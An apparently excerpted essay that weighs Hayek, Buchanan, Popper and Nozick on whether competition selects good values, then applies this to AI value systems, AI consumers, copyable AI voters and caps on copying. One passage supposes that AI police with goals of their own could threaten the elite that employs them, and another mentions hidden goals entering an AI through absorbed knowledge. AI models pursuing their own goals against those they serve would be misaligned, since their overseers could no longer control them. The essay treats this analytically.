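The economist James Buchanan thought that defenders of the market often conceded too much. His 1982 note *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* responds to a remark by the political theorist Norman Barry that spontaneous orders look like the product of an all-knowing designer. Buchanan objected that such remarks suggest a designer who really did know everyone's preferences could produce the same result by decree. The market's only advantage would then be that it needs less information.

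Hayek does sometimes write this way. In the 1968 lecture he says that we could produce more if somebody could collect everything people know at a central point and feed it into a computer, though he doesn't think anybody can.

Buchanan thinks that even an all-knowing designer would fail, because people don't have a complete list of preferences and don't know what they will choose until they face the choice. Before the mine flooded, the camper had no settled view on how much more she would pay for a can than for a jar, so on Buchanan's account there was nothing yet for the designer to know. The order of the market is whatever voluntary exchange produces, so it can't exist without the exchanges.

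Buchanan infers too quickly that because people don't know their own future choices, nobody could know them. He thinks we can deny this only by denying free will. But a mother often knows what her son will order in a restaurant before he opens the menu. If an official predicted every purchase correctly and had the goods delivered, people would get what they would have bought, without having chosen it or had a chance to refuse it. Buchanan judges an economic order by the process that produces it, so he would not consider this the same order.

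If, as Buchanan holds, the market's order is whatever people voluntarily exchange, we can't praise the market for reaching an efficient result, because there is no separate result to compare it with. It also becomes less clear that competition discovers anything, since the camper's preference may not have existed until she had to choose. Both versions need people who choose, but Buchanan's gives up part of Hayek's claim about knowledge. Sugden, in *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market*, regards the two men's visions of the market as significantly different but complementary.

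### Rules that spread without approval

A market depends on rules, including rules about property, contracts and honesty towards strangers. Hayek's second argument is about where such rules come from. He sets it out in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), develops it in the first and third volumes of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973 and 1979), and makes it the centre of *The Fatal Conceit*.

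Hayek opens the second chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* with an argument close to the market argument. He describes habits, skills and institutions as adaptations to past experience. People imitate others who have done better, guided by prices or by signs of moral and aesthetic esteem. Because we rarely know who knows best, he says, we trust the independent efforts of many people to produce "what we shall want when we see it". The people who see the result and want it are evaluators in the ordinary sense.

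A few pages later Hayek turns from people's means to their aims, and he no longer relies on evaluators. He writes that values change too, and that the decline of the groups that held the "wrong" beliefs, not individual wisdom, finally decides which values are good or bad. He adds that the aims of successful groups tend to become everybody's aims.

Hayek describes the mechanism in more detail in *The Fatal Conceit*. Human instincts suited small bands whose members knew one another and shared their aims. People disliked the rules of property and contract, which required them to restrain those instincts, for instance by trading with a stranger instead of sharing with a neighbour. The rules spread anyway, because groups that followed them had more children and took in more outsiders. In Hayek's words, "these constraints selected us". People hardly chose the rules, nobody intended an experiment,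 and most people never understood how the rules helped them.

Suppose a valley has two villages of 500 people each. The upper village shares its harvest and keeps strangers out. The lower village has private plots and keeps its bargains with traders, though many of its people think it heartless to let a neighbour go without. Trade gets the lower village through bad years, so it grows by 1% a year while the upper one grows by 0.5%. After 200 years, the lower village has about 3,660 people and the upper about 1,360. Nearly three quarters of the valley's people then live by the lower village's rules, even if nobody has changed their mind about those rules.

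Now suppose that the lower village grew at the same rate, but because it married girls off at thirteen and forbade women to leave. After 200 years it has just as many people, so measured by growth it is just as successful. The soup customers could reject a bad soup by not buying it, but the girls have no such power, and their misery affects the outcome only if it slows the village's growth.

It also matters how the rules spread. Some families might move from the upper village to the lower one because they visited and liked what they saw. Those families are evaluators, and their move is evidence that the lower village offers something people want. But the lower village might also send armed men to take the upper village's land, and a census would show the same spread of its rules. Hayek says that successful groups both took in outsiders and displaced other groups, and displacement can happen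 by force.

### From survival to benefit

The economist Viktor Vanberg raised his objections in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986), before *The Fatal Conceit* appeared. He first points out that there is no "market as such". People always trade under particular rules, which they enforce informally or through the state. If the law had allowed the soup companies to lie about what was in their cans, the same competition would have rewarded different companies.

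This makes it hard to defend the evolution of rules by appealing to the benefits of markets. Competition among sellers may serve people well because of the rules sellers follow, but rival groups often have no common rules. Hayek himself says that competition works beneficially only if those involved observe rules instead of resorting to force, a condition that was not met where one group displaced another by conquest.

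Another problem arises inside each group. The lower village does well when all its members deal honestly with traders. But a villager who cheats a pedlar keeps the money and still benefits from his neighbours' good name. If cheats prosper, honesty may die out in the village long before the village outgrows its rival. Vanberg (2019), in *Cultural evolution, group selection and downward causation*, argues that group selection cannot explain why a rule spreads unless we can specify a mechanism that turns the group's advantage into an incentive for its members. Villagers could provide such a mechanism by refusing to deal with cheats, but they would then be judging their neighbours by the rule, not asking whether the rule was good.

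Some of Hayek's defenders think the mechanism can be found. In *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?* (2000), Zywicki draws on *Unto Others*, in which the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson defend group selection in biology. He thinks much of their case applies equally to culture. *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) lists critics' descriptions of the theory, from "bizarre" to "fatalistic", and assesses it against more recent work. If these defenders are right, Hayek's account of how morals developed is better than his critics allowed, but it still wouldn't follow that the winning rules were good for the people who lived under them.

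*The Evolution of the Market*, a review of *The Fatal Conceit*, argues that if evolution has any purpose it is replication, and that success at replicating is not an adequate reason for leaving something alone. It adds that this objection raises a problem of its own, because if evolution also produced our moral sense, we seem to have no firm ground for calling anything good.

Sugden (1993), in *Normative judgments and spontaneous order*, rejects the argument from group selection but finds a stronger one in Hayek's work. He thinks Hayek relies more on showing that the rules of particular orders, such as the market and the common law, help each person pursue her own ends, whatever they are. Sugden calls this kind of argument contractarian, meaning that it justifies rules as terms people could agree on. Hayek's 1968 lecture fits this reading well, since it defends the market by its benefits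 to a person picked at random. By that standard, the girl married at thirteen has a complaint that the villagers can't answer by pointing to their numbers.

Buchanan wanted to keep Hayek's argument about markets but drop its extension to rules. In *Hayek and the Forces of History*, his comment on *The Fatal Conceit*, he agrees that too many ill-advised attempts to redesign our rules could bring down the civil order. But he insists that people can build and improve the rules within which a market works, and he thinks Hayek pays too little attention to the difference between choosing rules and choosing outcomes. For example, someone can choose a rule against false labels on soup without having any view about which soup should sell best.

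### Hayek's disclaimers

Hayek anticipated much of this. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, just before the sentence about declining groups, he says it is a mistake to infer what our values ought to be from the fact that evolution produced them. He also says in that chapter that people may keep a habit long after it has become an obstacle. In *The Fatal Conceit* he denies that evolved rules always help the population following them to survive and grow, and says economic analysis has to show that they do. He doesn't think competition among rules exempts any rule from criticism, if only because rulers have so often interfered with that competition by force. He even allows people to reject inherited morals, provided they do it cautiously and piece by piece.

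His defenders make good use of these passages. *Bridging the Gap Between Evolution and Natural Law* cites one of them against the charge that Hayek commits the naturalistic fallacy, here the mistake of inferring that something is right because it evolved. Whitman, in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, deals with a related charge, named after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best. The philosopher John Gray, for instance, says that Hayek often treats the mere persistence of a tradition as a sign that it must be useful. Whitman agrees with such critics that evolution doesn't guarantee good results, but thinks they are wrong to accuse Hayek of believing that it does. His defence drew a published reply, *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?*

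Hayek clearly rejects the crude view that whatever survives is good, but he holds a weaker one. He says that understanding cultural evolution shifts the benefit of the doubt to established rules and puts the burden of proof on reformers. This is often sensible. If a village has kept a rule through centuries of famine and war, the rule at least didn't ruin the people who lived by it, so a reformer who can't say what it is for should hesitate before abolishing it.

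But this presumption depends on a long record under conditions like the present ones, and Hayek admits that a rule may stop working when conditions change. A value system that a company trained into an AI last year has no such record. If the presumption favours anything in the dispute over copying, it favours the older human institutions that fast-multiplying AIs might displace.

### What each kind of competition can find out

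Hayek's argument for markets depends on buyers evaluating products, though the buyers can be fairly ignorant. They have to notice how well a product serves them and be free to refuse it, and the seller has to lose something when they refuse. The argument doesn't require the buyers to be human. But a product succeeds by serving the buyers' ends, so what counts as success may change if the buyers change.

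Through a market with such buyers, people can find out what is scarce, what things cost to make, and what particular people will give up to get them. Much of this knowledge is temporary. Hayek contrasts it with the lasting regularities that scientists look for, whose value has plenty of time to become clear. When the flooded mine reopens, some of what the soup companies learned will be out of date. Even while market knowledge is current, it is about how to serve the aims people have, not which aims they ought to have.

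The argument about rules doesn't require evaluators. It can support the claim that, in past conditions, groups with certain rules grew and displaced other groups. That may be an important fact that no planner could have predicted, but it isn't a discovery of better values. Hayek can't consistently call it one, since he holds that we can never know a universally valid system of ethics. He even doubts that calling a new state of affairs better has a definite meaning when our aims have changed along with our circumstances.

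The decentralist who objects to a cap on copying says that better AI value systems tend to spread. Hayek's market argument supports this only if "better" means better at giving customers what they want, and only for differences customers can detect. His evolutionary argument doesn't depend on customers, but it supports the claim only if "better" means better at multiplying. The legislator already expects the system that multiplies fastest to win, but she would still want to know how it treats the people who have to live with it.

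## Popper and Nozick on correcting errors and filtering ways of life

In Hayek's account of moral rules, a village ruined by a bad rule dwindles and a neighbouring one takes its place, whether or not the villagers learn anything from it. Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Vienna-born philosopher of science and a friend of Hayek's, thought people could do better by finding fault with a rule and dropping it before it ruins them. The American philosopher Robert Nozick relied instead on people's freedom to leave their community. Popper and Nozick both wanted people to try out many ideas, but they had different accounts of how the bad ones are eliminated.

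### Letting theories die

Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, describes the growth of knowledge in four steps:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is a problem, and TT is a tentative theory about how to solve it. EE is error elimination, which in science happens mostly through critical discussion. P2 is the new problem that comes out of the discussion.

Suppose a town has twelve serious crashes a year on its main road (P1), and the council installs speed bumps (TT). After a year, crashes have fallen to five, but ambulance crews report that the bumps add two minutes to every trip to hospital (EE). The council now has to slow cars without slowing ambulances (P2), and might try narrower bumps that a wide vehicle can straddle.

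Popper judges progress by how much the new problem differs from the old one. If the speed bumps had merely moved the crashes to the next street, the council would still have essentially the same problem, and Popper thinks that failure can be a decisive objection to a theory. He also recommends trying several rival theories where possible, so the council might put a camera on another road and compare the results. In his view, a theory that survives these tests is still unproven, because someone may later find a mistake in it.

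Popper also applies the scheme to living things. Every species has to reproduce, and by Darwin's standard it has found a good solution if it survives. If it dies out, the solution disappears with it. A partial success can also lead to a new problem. For example, parents and offspring may grow so close together that they threaten to suffocate one another, and the species may then develop a way of scattering its offspring.

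Elsewhere in the book, Popper compares an amoeba with Einstein. Both proceed by trial and error, but a mistake may kill the amoeba, whereas Einstein looks for mistakes in his theory and tries to let the theory die in his place. He can do this because a theory can exist outside the person who thought of it. Popper compares theories to honey, which bees make, store and eat. A bee usually eats some honey that other bees made, and people can likewise use theories they didn't think of. Once a theory is in a book, other people can refute it without harming its author.

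### What criticism needs

This works only if there is a standard for judging the results. In the speed bump example the standard is fewer injuries, and without it the council couldn't say whether the change from twelve crashes to five is an improvement. In science the standard is truth. Popper says that scientists aim at theories that correspond to the facts, and a theory can fail to do so even if every textbook has adopted it. For a species, however, survival is both the result and the measure of success. Competing value systems would need a standard other than survival, as Muldoon's competing communities did.

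The town also needs critics. The ambulance crews have to notice the delay, which takes no expertise on roads, and the council has to listen. Finally, the council must be able to undo what it did. It can dig up the bumps in a week, but if it had knocked down three hundred houses to straighten the road, the crews' complaint would have come too late for the people who lived in them.

### Small reforms and removable rulers

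Popper applied similar ideas to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he called part of his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In the passage quoted in The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement*, he says a closed society has a magical attitude to its customs and holds to them rigidly, while individuals in an open society face personal decisions. Members of an open society can criticise their rules and rulers and replace them without violence.

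Popper recommends piecemeal social engineering, changing one institution at a time to address a specific problem and watching what happens. He opposes utopian engineering, rebuilding all of society to match an ideal. Reformers who change everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. They also need a great deal of power, and since such sweeping change will hurt some people, they are tempted to silence the complaints that would have revealed their mistakes. A small reform may also fail to achieve its aim, but it does less damage and people can reverse it.

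Popper's view of government follows the same pattern. He replaces the old question of who should rule with the question of how to organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage (quoted in NZ Skeptics' *Popper's Theory of Democracy*, 2023). In Der Spiegel (1987), he says there are only two forms of state, those in which people can get rid of the government without bloodshed and those in which they can't.

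In the theses reproduced in Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010), Popper argues that winning an election doesn't make a government right. He imagines everybody under six feet tall voting to make everybody over six feet pay all the taxes. He calls any government a tyranny if it fails to protect the institutions through which a minority can work for peaceful change.

Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* objects that Popper's definition of democracy doesn't help when voters remove the rulers who believe in democracy. Popper knew this danger. China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025) quotes the academics James Kierstead and Michael Johnston, who point out that he had lived through the German parliament's vote to hand power to Hitler's cabinet. He answers that a democrat accepts majority decisions to keep the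 institutions working, and so may resist a majority that wants to abolish them. His answer is consistent, but with it he comes close to admitting that some trials are too dangerous to allow because nobody could end them by the means that started them.

### Winning and being right

Much of the book attacks historicism, Popper's name for the belief that history is moving towards a fixed end. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) cites the Apostles awaiting the second coming and the Marxists awaiting the collapse of capitalism. Popper denies that anyone can predict history in this way, and argues that even a correct prediction wouldn't tell us what is right.

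Popper bases this on a distinction between facts and decisions. Most large societies of the past kept slaves, but we can't infer from that whether we should. Somebody has to decide, and is responsible for the decision. Popper thinks that people make their own moral standards, but that the standards aren't arbitrary, since some are better than others.

In "The Moral Theory of Historicism", a chapter in the second volume of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper applies the distinction to a view he finds in Marxism. On this view, the right morality is that of the class that is going to win, so a sensible person finds out which class that is and joins it. Popper calls this moral futurism. He thinks it is no better than the conservative belief that whoever holds power now is right, because it only replaces present power with future power.

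Suppose a historian had proved in 1940 that the Nazis would rule Europe for a thousand years. A Frenchwoman who read the proof would have learned something about her prospects, but she would still have had to decide whether to help the Nazis. Siding with them because they would win would also have been a moral decision, and the proof wouldn't have justified it.

Popper defended open competition among ideas but denied that victory proves worth. He still believed that people can learn about values. In a 1961 addendum, he says that we have no test for whether a standard is right, but that we can discover mistakes in our standards and improve them. His examples include the discovery that cruelty is bad and the improvement of the golden rule by treating people, where possible, as they themselves want to be treated. He admits that the idea of a right standard is less clear than the idea of a true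 statement, which makes errors harder to eliminate in ethics than in physics.

This supports the decentralist's case for having many AI value systems open to criticism, and it is compatible with the idea that criticism might teach us which are better. But it doesn't support using market share to decide which are better.

### A framework for many utopias

Some institutions only work together, so a piecemeal reformer may never find out whether a very different arrangement would have been better. Nozick's solution in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is to let a few hundred people try the whole arrangement while everyone else watches. Most of the book defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. The tenth and last chapter argues for the same state by asking what utopia would be like if people differ.

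Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, but everyone in it can do the same and leave yours for their own. He calls a world an "association" if all its members are free to leave, and an "east-berlin" if some are not. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another stable association that they would rather join.

Tyrannies fail this test. If you make yourself king of ninety-nine farmers and take half of their harvest, they would do better in the same world without you, so they leave. More generally, if A is the membership of a stable association, there is no smaller group S within A whose members would all be better off in an association consisting only of S. (Nozick writes of "rational creatures", by which he means beings with whatever properties give humans their full rights. He leaves open what those properties are, so his model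 isn't limited to human beings.)

The nearest thing in real life is a wide range of communities that people can leave, reshape, and join if the members admit them. Nozick calls this the framework. He doesn't believe that one community could suit everyone, and he supports this with a long list of people that includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, the baseball player Yogi Berra and the reader's parents.

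Nozick thinks that even if one kind of society were best for everybody, we would need the framework to find it. A design device produces a single thing by working out what it should be like. Nozick asks us to picture cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and wonders why we think we are better placed to do so. A filter device starts with many candidates and removes some of them. Building a filter requires knowing only some of the faults you want to exclude, which generally takes less knowledge than specifying the finished product.

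In practice people use both design and filtering. Robert Owen designed his villages, and Nozick would let him build them, just as he would let monks, communists and crackpots build theirs, as long as they could persuade people to move in. Residents then filter the communities by leaving or changing the ones they don't like. As communities improve, people reject arrangements they once accepted as the best available, and their ideas for new communities often improve too. People can also return to a rejected idea when conditions change, whereas a species can't easily recover a mutation it has lost.

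Nozick doesn't claim that freedom produces the most learning. In a footnote, he discusses writers who defend liberty by arguing that it leads to the best rate of experimentation. If "best" means whatever rate free people choose, he finds the claim uninteresting. If it means anything else, a government might do better by taxing people who refuse to experiment. He is content to let people stagnate if they want to. A decentralist who defends unlimited copying because of what we learn from it therefore can't rely on Nozick, since we might learn more under a rule that forced AI companies to be more varied.

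### What the filter removes

According to Nozick, the result of a filter depends on which candidates go into it and which qualities it selects against. Suppose a valley contains a pottery commune whose members are happy but poor, and a mining town whose residents are miserable but whose mine makes a fortune. If communities close when they run out of money, only the town survives. If they close when their members leave, and leaving is easy, only the commune survives. Someone who saw only the survivor couldn't tell from its survival what it was good at.

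Nozick counts evolution as a filter and warns against looking down on what filters produce, since evolution produced us. But for utopia he wants a filter that works through people's decisions, because the purpose is to get communities that people will choose to live in. He also thinks that nobody can write in advance a rule that would reject all the bad communities and no others, although we can often recognise an exception when we meet one. For example, a rule against communities with very low incomes would have closed many monasteries.

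He admits that this last argument doesn't fully establish his conclusion. Courts also decide case by case, so the argument shows that somebody must judge particular cases but not that each person must judge for herself.

### The cost of leaving

Leaving a community is a judgement on it that affects whether it continues, but it gives very little information. When Anna leaves the mining town, the managers learn that she preferred somewhere else, but not whether she left because of the dust, the school or trouble with a relative.

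People's decisions to stay are even harder to interpret. Nozick says that people accept a community's faults, as with any other package, when no alternative is worth its extra cost. Suppose Anna would pay £3,000 to live in the commune instead of her town, but moving would cost her £10,000 in travel, lost wages and a house she can't sell. She stays, and the town could become almost £7,000 worse for her before she left. A community can therefore do better under Nozick's filter just by making it expensive to leave.

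Nozick acknowledges much of this, noting that people have to find out about other communities and pay to move, and that some communities may try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He also grants that "don't join" is a stronger reply to someone who dislikes a community than "leave", because leaving is hard for someone who has spent years building a life there. That difficulty matters most when the community changes after they have joined.

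As a remedy, Nozick suggests that the wider society could require a community to compensate members who object to a change, and they could use the money to move. But he then decides that this is unnecessary because people can write the same terms into their contracts when they join.

The contract gives the least protection to people with the fewest alternatives. A skilled potter wanted by three communes can insist on good terms, while someone with nowhere else to go has to take what she can get. Few people also know at twenty what they will want compensation for at fifty. The legal requirement that Nozick drops would protect these people better, although it would also make useful changes more expensive.

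Nozick does want a central authority to enforce the right to leave, and he admits that its rules would be complicated. A member who wants to leave may have trained at the community's expense after agreeing to use his skills there, or he may be abandoning a family or escaping punishment. Nozick gives no rules for such cases. Unlike Mill, he also thinks a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, so an adult could give up the right to leave altogether.

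### Children who never joined

A girl who grows up in a strict community has signed no contract, has no savings, and may not know that other communities exist. Nozick says that children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives. He recognizes that their community may think it important to keep them from hearing about a community with great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, but he does not resolve this conflict.

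Telling the girl about other communities may not be enough, because she will judge them by standards that her own community taught her. A defender of Nozick can reply that every child learns standards from the community she grows up in. A child raised under a single national way of life would too, and she would have no neighbouring communities to compare it with. This is a good reason to prefer many communities to one, but it is also a reason to make every community show its children how other people live, even if their parents object.

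Nozick needs such a rule more than he acknowledges. He says that if all adults contracted out of the framework, it would start to operate again when the next generation came of age. That can happen only if the next generation knows it has other options.

In a footnote on genetic engineering, Nozick favours a "genetic supermarket", in which parents choose their children's traits within certain moral limits, over a central authority that decides what kinds of people there should be. The children have to live with these choices but have no part in making them. Nozick adds that a government worried about the balance of the sexes could keep it equal by pairing couples who want a boy with couples who want a girl. A cap on copies of an AI system would be similar in one respect, since it would limit how common any one kind became without deciding which kinds people could choose.

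### How a failed trial ends

Suppose a village stops vaccinating its children. If things go as Popper would hope, a villager compares the village's death count with the next valley's, others check her figures, and the village starts vaccinating again. Some children have already died, but the village survives and its people know why they changed their minds.

Under Nozick's framework, worried families can move away and have their children vaccinated elsewhere without anyone having to win the argument. The village may empty, or it may keep a core of firm believers whose children go on dying. Outsiders can see that people left, but they have to ask the families to find out why.

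If the villagers neither criticise the policy nor leave, disease may end the trial by killing them. Their neighbours might then take over the land, as successful groups displaced others in Hayek's account, and attribute the deaths to bad luck. If the policy made the children miserable without killing them, it might never end.

An AI value system could also end in any of these ways. Its developer might retrain it after critics expose a fault, its users might leave, or it might run out of money, which was the only way to fail in the simulated market for arithmetic.

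## The case that these arguments hold for AI

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, give the fullest argument that markets and democracy will still work in a world full of advanced AI. They ask which institutions are likely to lead to good outcomes, and leave open what the best outcomes would be.

They identify the conditions that each standard argument for markets and democracy depends on, then ask whether those conditions would survive advanced AI, explosive industrial growth and the settlement of space. They conclude that most of the arguments stay as strong as they are now or get stronger.

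Goldstein and Salib do expect one argument, a standard one for majority voting, to matter less once technology makes individual predictions very accurate. The argument is that if each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, the majority will pick it about 98% of the time.

### What a central AI could learn

AI poses an obvious challenge to Hayek's argument about knowledge, since he wrote before any machine could read everything people write. Goldstein and Salib reply that markets do two things with information. They aggregate it, which a powerful AI might do as well or better, but they also elicit it, by offering people products at various prices and letting them choose. Much of what people know about their own wants is tacit, meaning they can't put it into words. Goldstein and Salib also mention a stronger view, close to Buchanan's, that some of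 this information doesn't exist until people choose.

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, are less confident that knowledge will stay dispersed. They ask whether the local manager or headquarters should own the ovens in a chain of cafés. The manager must put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. She will put in more if she owns the ovens, because she could still use them if she fell out with headquarters. But headquarters can run several cafés together, which may make her effort more productive.

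Suppose a little more effort by the manager is worth v when she works with headquarters and uses only her own café's ovens. If headquarters owns both cafés' ovens and coordinates their use, the effort is worth λv. If she works alone with her own ovens, it is worth αv, where α is between 0 and 1. Under the model's rule for dividing the profits, the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is:

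- λv/6 if headquarters owns the ovens
- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns them

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the ovens, so central ownership is better for the business whenever this condition holds. For example, if the manager could get a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), central ownership is better when coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60%.

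Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point that the manager can't pass on her local knowledge. Headquarters may own both sets of ovens, but it can't use the second set without the second manager's knowledge, so owning them doesn't improve its bargaining position with the first manager. Her incentive under central ownership falls to v/6, which is less than v/6 + αv/2 whenever she could earn anything alone. The manager should therefore own the ovens, much as Hayek would have said.

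But if AI can record what the manager knows, headquarters can own that knowledge too, and the first calculation applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI already does some of this by digitising old records, learning skills from traces of how people work, and finding patterns people had missed. They suggest that Walmart's central data centre may hold more information than a local shopkeeper has about which customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation.

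Goldstein and Salib's distinction partly answers this. Walmart knows about the ice cream only because customers chose it, and its records would soon go out of date if it stopped offering them a choice. But Walmart can learn this centrally, by offering the flavours itself. Eliciting information requires people who choose, but not always many independent sellers. Similarly, one AI company could offer the obedient, protective and thrifty assistants as three settings of one product and see which its users prefer. It would learn much of what three competing companies would, though not how people would respond to an assistant that its managers never thought of or didn't want to sell.

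Cosmos Institute makes a stronger claim in its essay on decentralised AI, that no central authority, "human or AI", could ever gather the knowledge needed to plan an economy, because that knowledge exists only in local practice. Its examples are a diplomat's ability to read a room and an entrepreneur's sense of an opportunity. But Cosmos also expects that AI agents that take part in markets can absorb our tacit knowledge. If an agent can pick up a diplomat's skill by working beside her, a company that runs a million copies of the agent may be able to pool what they all learn. The company still wouldn't have everything people know, but this possibility makes it hard to defend the claim that no central authority could ever gather enough knowledge to plan an economy.

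Pooling knowledge may also have limits. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI might send copies of itself to learn about, say, Indonesia and then absorb what they learned. He thinks this would be risky, because the information could contain viruses or hidden goals that change the AI or destroy it. If he is right, even a very capable central AI would have to leave some knowledge with the copies that acquired it. This is speculation about systems that nobody has built.

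Goldstein and Salib have another argument for markets, which applies even if a central AI learned everything. Under certain assumptions, competitive markets produce a Pareto efficient allocation, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Governments can reach any other efficient allocation by redistributing wealth beforehand. So even a perfect AI planner couldn't improve things for some people without hurting others, though it might run the economy more cheaply. The assumptions never hold exactly, because of monopolies, pollution and the cost of making deals, but Goldstein and Salib think AI may reduce some of these problems, for instance by making fraud easier to detect.

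### Choosing for oneself

The Cosmos Institute essay argues that AI should serve people whose needs nobody can fully know in advance, and help them deliberate well about their own purposes. The second aim draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who visited the United States in 1831 and admired how New England townspeople founded schools and built bridges without waiting for orders. He thought that people who depend on others for every decision gradually lose the ability to decide.

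The essay warns that AI could become an "autocomplete for life", suggesting a person's next job or relationship as a phone suggests the next word. Each suggestion might be harmless on its own, but the essay argues that markets need genuine choices rooted in people's own circumstances, and that passively accepted recommendations cannot replace them.

In this essay, the evaluators are people. AI agents may trade alongside them, but people have to do enough of the judging themselves to stay good at it. Mill similarly thought that choosing exercises the faculties we need for choosing well. This condition is stricter than those most markets impose. If nearly everybody let an assistant pick their next assistant, one company might win the whole market, and its success would mostly reflect what assistants recommend.

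### Which preferences should exist

Goldstein and Salib let AIs do more of the evaluating. They accept that a future market might serve both human and AI consumers, and think it would work by the same basic mechanisms as today's. When an AI acts for a person, the law can punish that person for the AI's bad behavior. When an AI has its own goals, they would give it legal rights and duties so that it has an incentive to behave well.

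This may well keep the market working, but as AI buyers grow richer, companies will have more reason to make what AIs want. Goldstein and Salib measure welfare by how fully agents get what they prefer, so it matters a great deal who decides what the new agents prefer.

Suppose a company can build a million AIs that want to do mathematics, or a million that want only to rearrange virtual boxes. The boxes are much cheaper to provide. A good market would satisfy either million, and either result could be Pareto efficient. But the theorems about efficiency only cover ways of dividing goods among agents who already exist and already have their preferences, so the company can't use them to decide which million to build. If we just counted satisfied preferences, we would choose the box-movers because we could afford more of them. That may be right, but justifying it requires an argument from outside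 the economics.

Redistribution raises the same difficulty. Goldstein and Salib want to tax the rich to help the poor because an extra pound helps a poor person more than a rich one. If AIs can have wellbeing, the same reasoning would justify giving money to whichever AIs wanted it most intensely, and their makers could profit by building more such AIs.

A defender can reply that liberals have always faced this problem, since parents and advertisers shape what people want. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. Goldstein and Salib themselves point out that parents have little control over their children's detailed political preferences, while creators can tune AIs' preferences to their own liking far more easily. They also say that the best rules for including AIs depend on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally, and how it relates to human wellbeing. People can't answer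 those questions through a market, although they might use one while they argue about them.

If companies can make customers as well as products, a value system could succeed by creating agents who approve of it. This is a serious problem for decentralists who expect better AI values to win more customers.

### What Marx got wrong

Goldstein and Salib compare today's gloomier forecasts about AI with those of Karl Marx. He saw real pressures in the early industrial economy, such as falling wages and the concentration of wealth and power, and predicted they would end in a crisis. They think he was wrong because he didn't work out how markets and governments would respond. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and political power is more widely shared. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie built enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the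 world market today.

They also argue that nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined that people who would once have mined coal might work as ultrasound technicians. So our inability to say exactly how society will cope with AI is only weak evidence that it won't.

This is a good objection to any forecast that extends a trend without accounting for how people will react to it. It is weaker evidence about who will benefit from the reaction. The Industrial Revolution changed what people did for a living, but the workers, customers and voters were still human beings with much the same needs as their grandparents. Advanced AI could change who does the work, who buys the products and perhaps who votes.

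The difference shows up in one of Goldstein and Salib's arguments, a well-known model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, a rich elite faces a poor majority that may revolt. The elite would like to keep the peace by promising to pay higher taxes, but the poor expect it to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because a right to vote is hard to take back. The poor get the vote because they can threaten to revolt.

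Goldstein and Salib find it hard to say whether the threat of revolt will survive. New technology may help a state detect a revolt, or it may put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens. When other writers suggest that governments could use AIs to make resistance impossible, Goldstein and Salib reply that those AIs may have goals of their own, and that poor AIs may want taxes and transfers too. The model could then still work, but with AIs in place of the workers, because an elite that feared its AI police more than its citizens would have good reason to share its wealth with the police.

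They have another answer, which doesn't rely on the threat of revolt. Voters who lose their jobs to AI will demand redistribution, and if they get enough of it they will remain the economy's main customers. This is plausible as long as human voters keep control of taxation.

### Voters who can be copied

Goldstein and Salib think AIs can join markets without breaking them, but they don't extend this view to democracy. Copying an AI costs much less than raising a new human voter, and the AI's maker may know exactly how it will vote, while nobody can be sure how a person will vote.

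If every AI had one vote and cost £10 a year to run, one rich person could match the votes of a country's 50 million human voters for £500 million a year. Copying would also weaken the argument that majorities judge better than individuals. A majority of 101 independent voters can be far more reliable than any one of them, but 101 identical copies of an AI that all make the same judgement are right no more often than a single copy.

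Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies without choosing among them. A country could deny the vote to AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, since their votes would duplicate that person's. It could cap AIs' combined share of the vote, or limit how many copies anyone may make. Or it could allow copying but require random variation in the copies' political views, or require makers to give every copy basic liberal values. They think many of these rules should be in the constitution, so that an ordinary majority can't repeal them.

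The legislator who wants to cap copying could therefore quote two of the decentralist's best allies. They want a limit in order to protect elections, so their reason doesn't automatically apply to a company that runs a million copies of a tax adviser. But a liberal can use it to justify restricting copying without claiming to know which values are best. We might even learn more from the random variation than from unlimited copying, because it prevents one set of views from filling the electorate. This defense doesn't cover giving every copy liberal values, since somebody has to choose those values before the AIs have tried living by any others.

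### Correcting mistakes and living with disagreement

Goldstein and Salib argue that Popper's case for democracy, that it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, may become more important. Advanced technology widens the range of possible futures, so governments will know less about which policies are right. It may also let a dictator live and rule for centuries. Democracies can also improve how they correct mistakes, for instance by amending the constitution or adopting a new voting system.

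But Goldstein and Salib say that losing parties accept an election because they expect a chance to win a later one. A party whose opponents can create voters by copying has no such chance. The argument from error correction therefore depends on solving this problem first.

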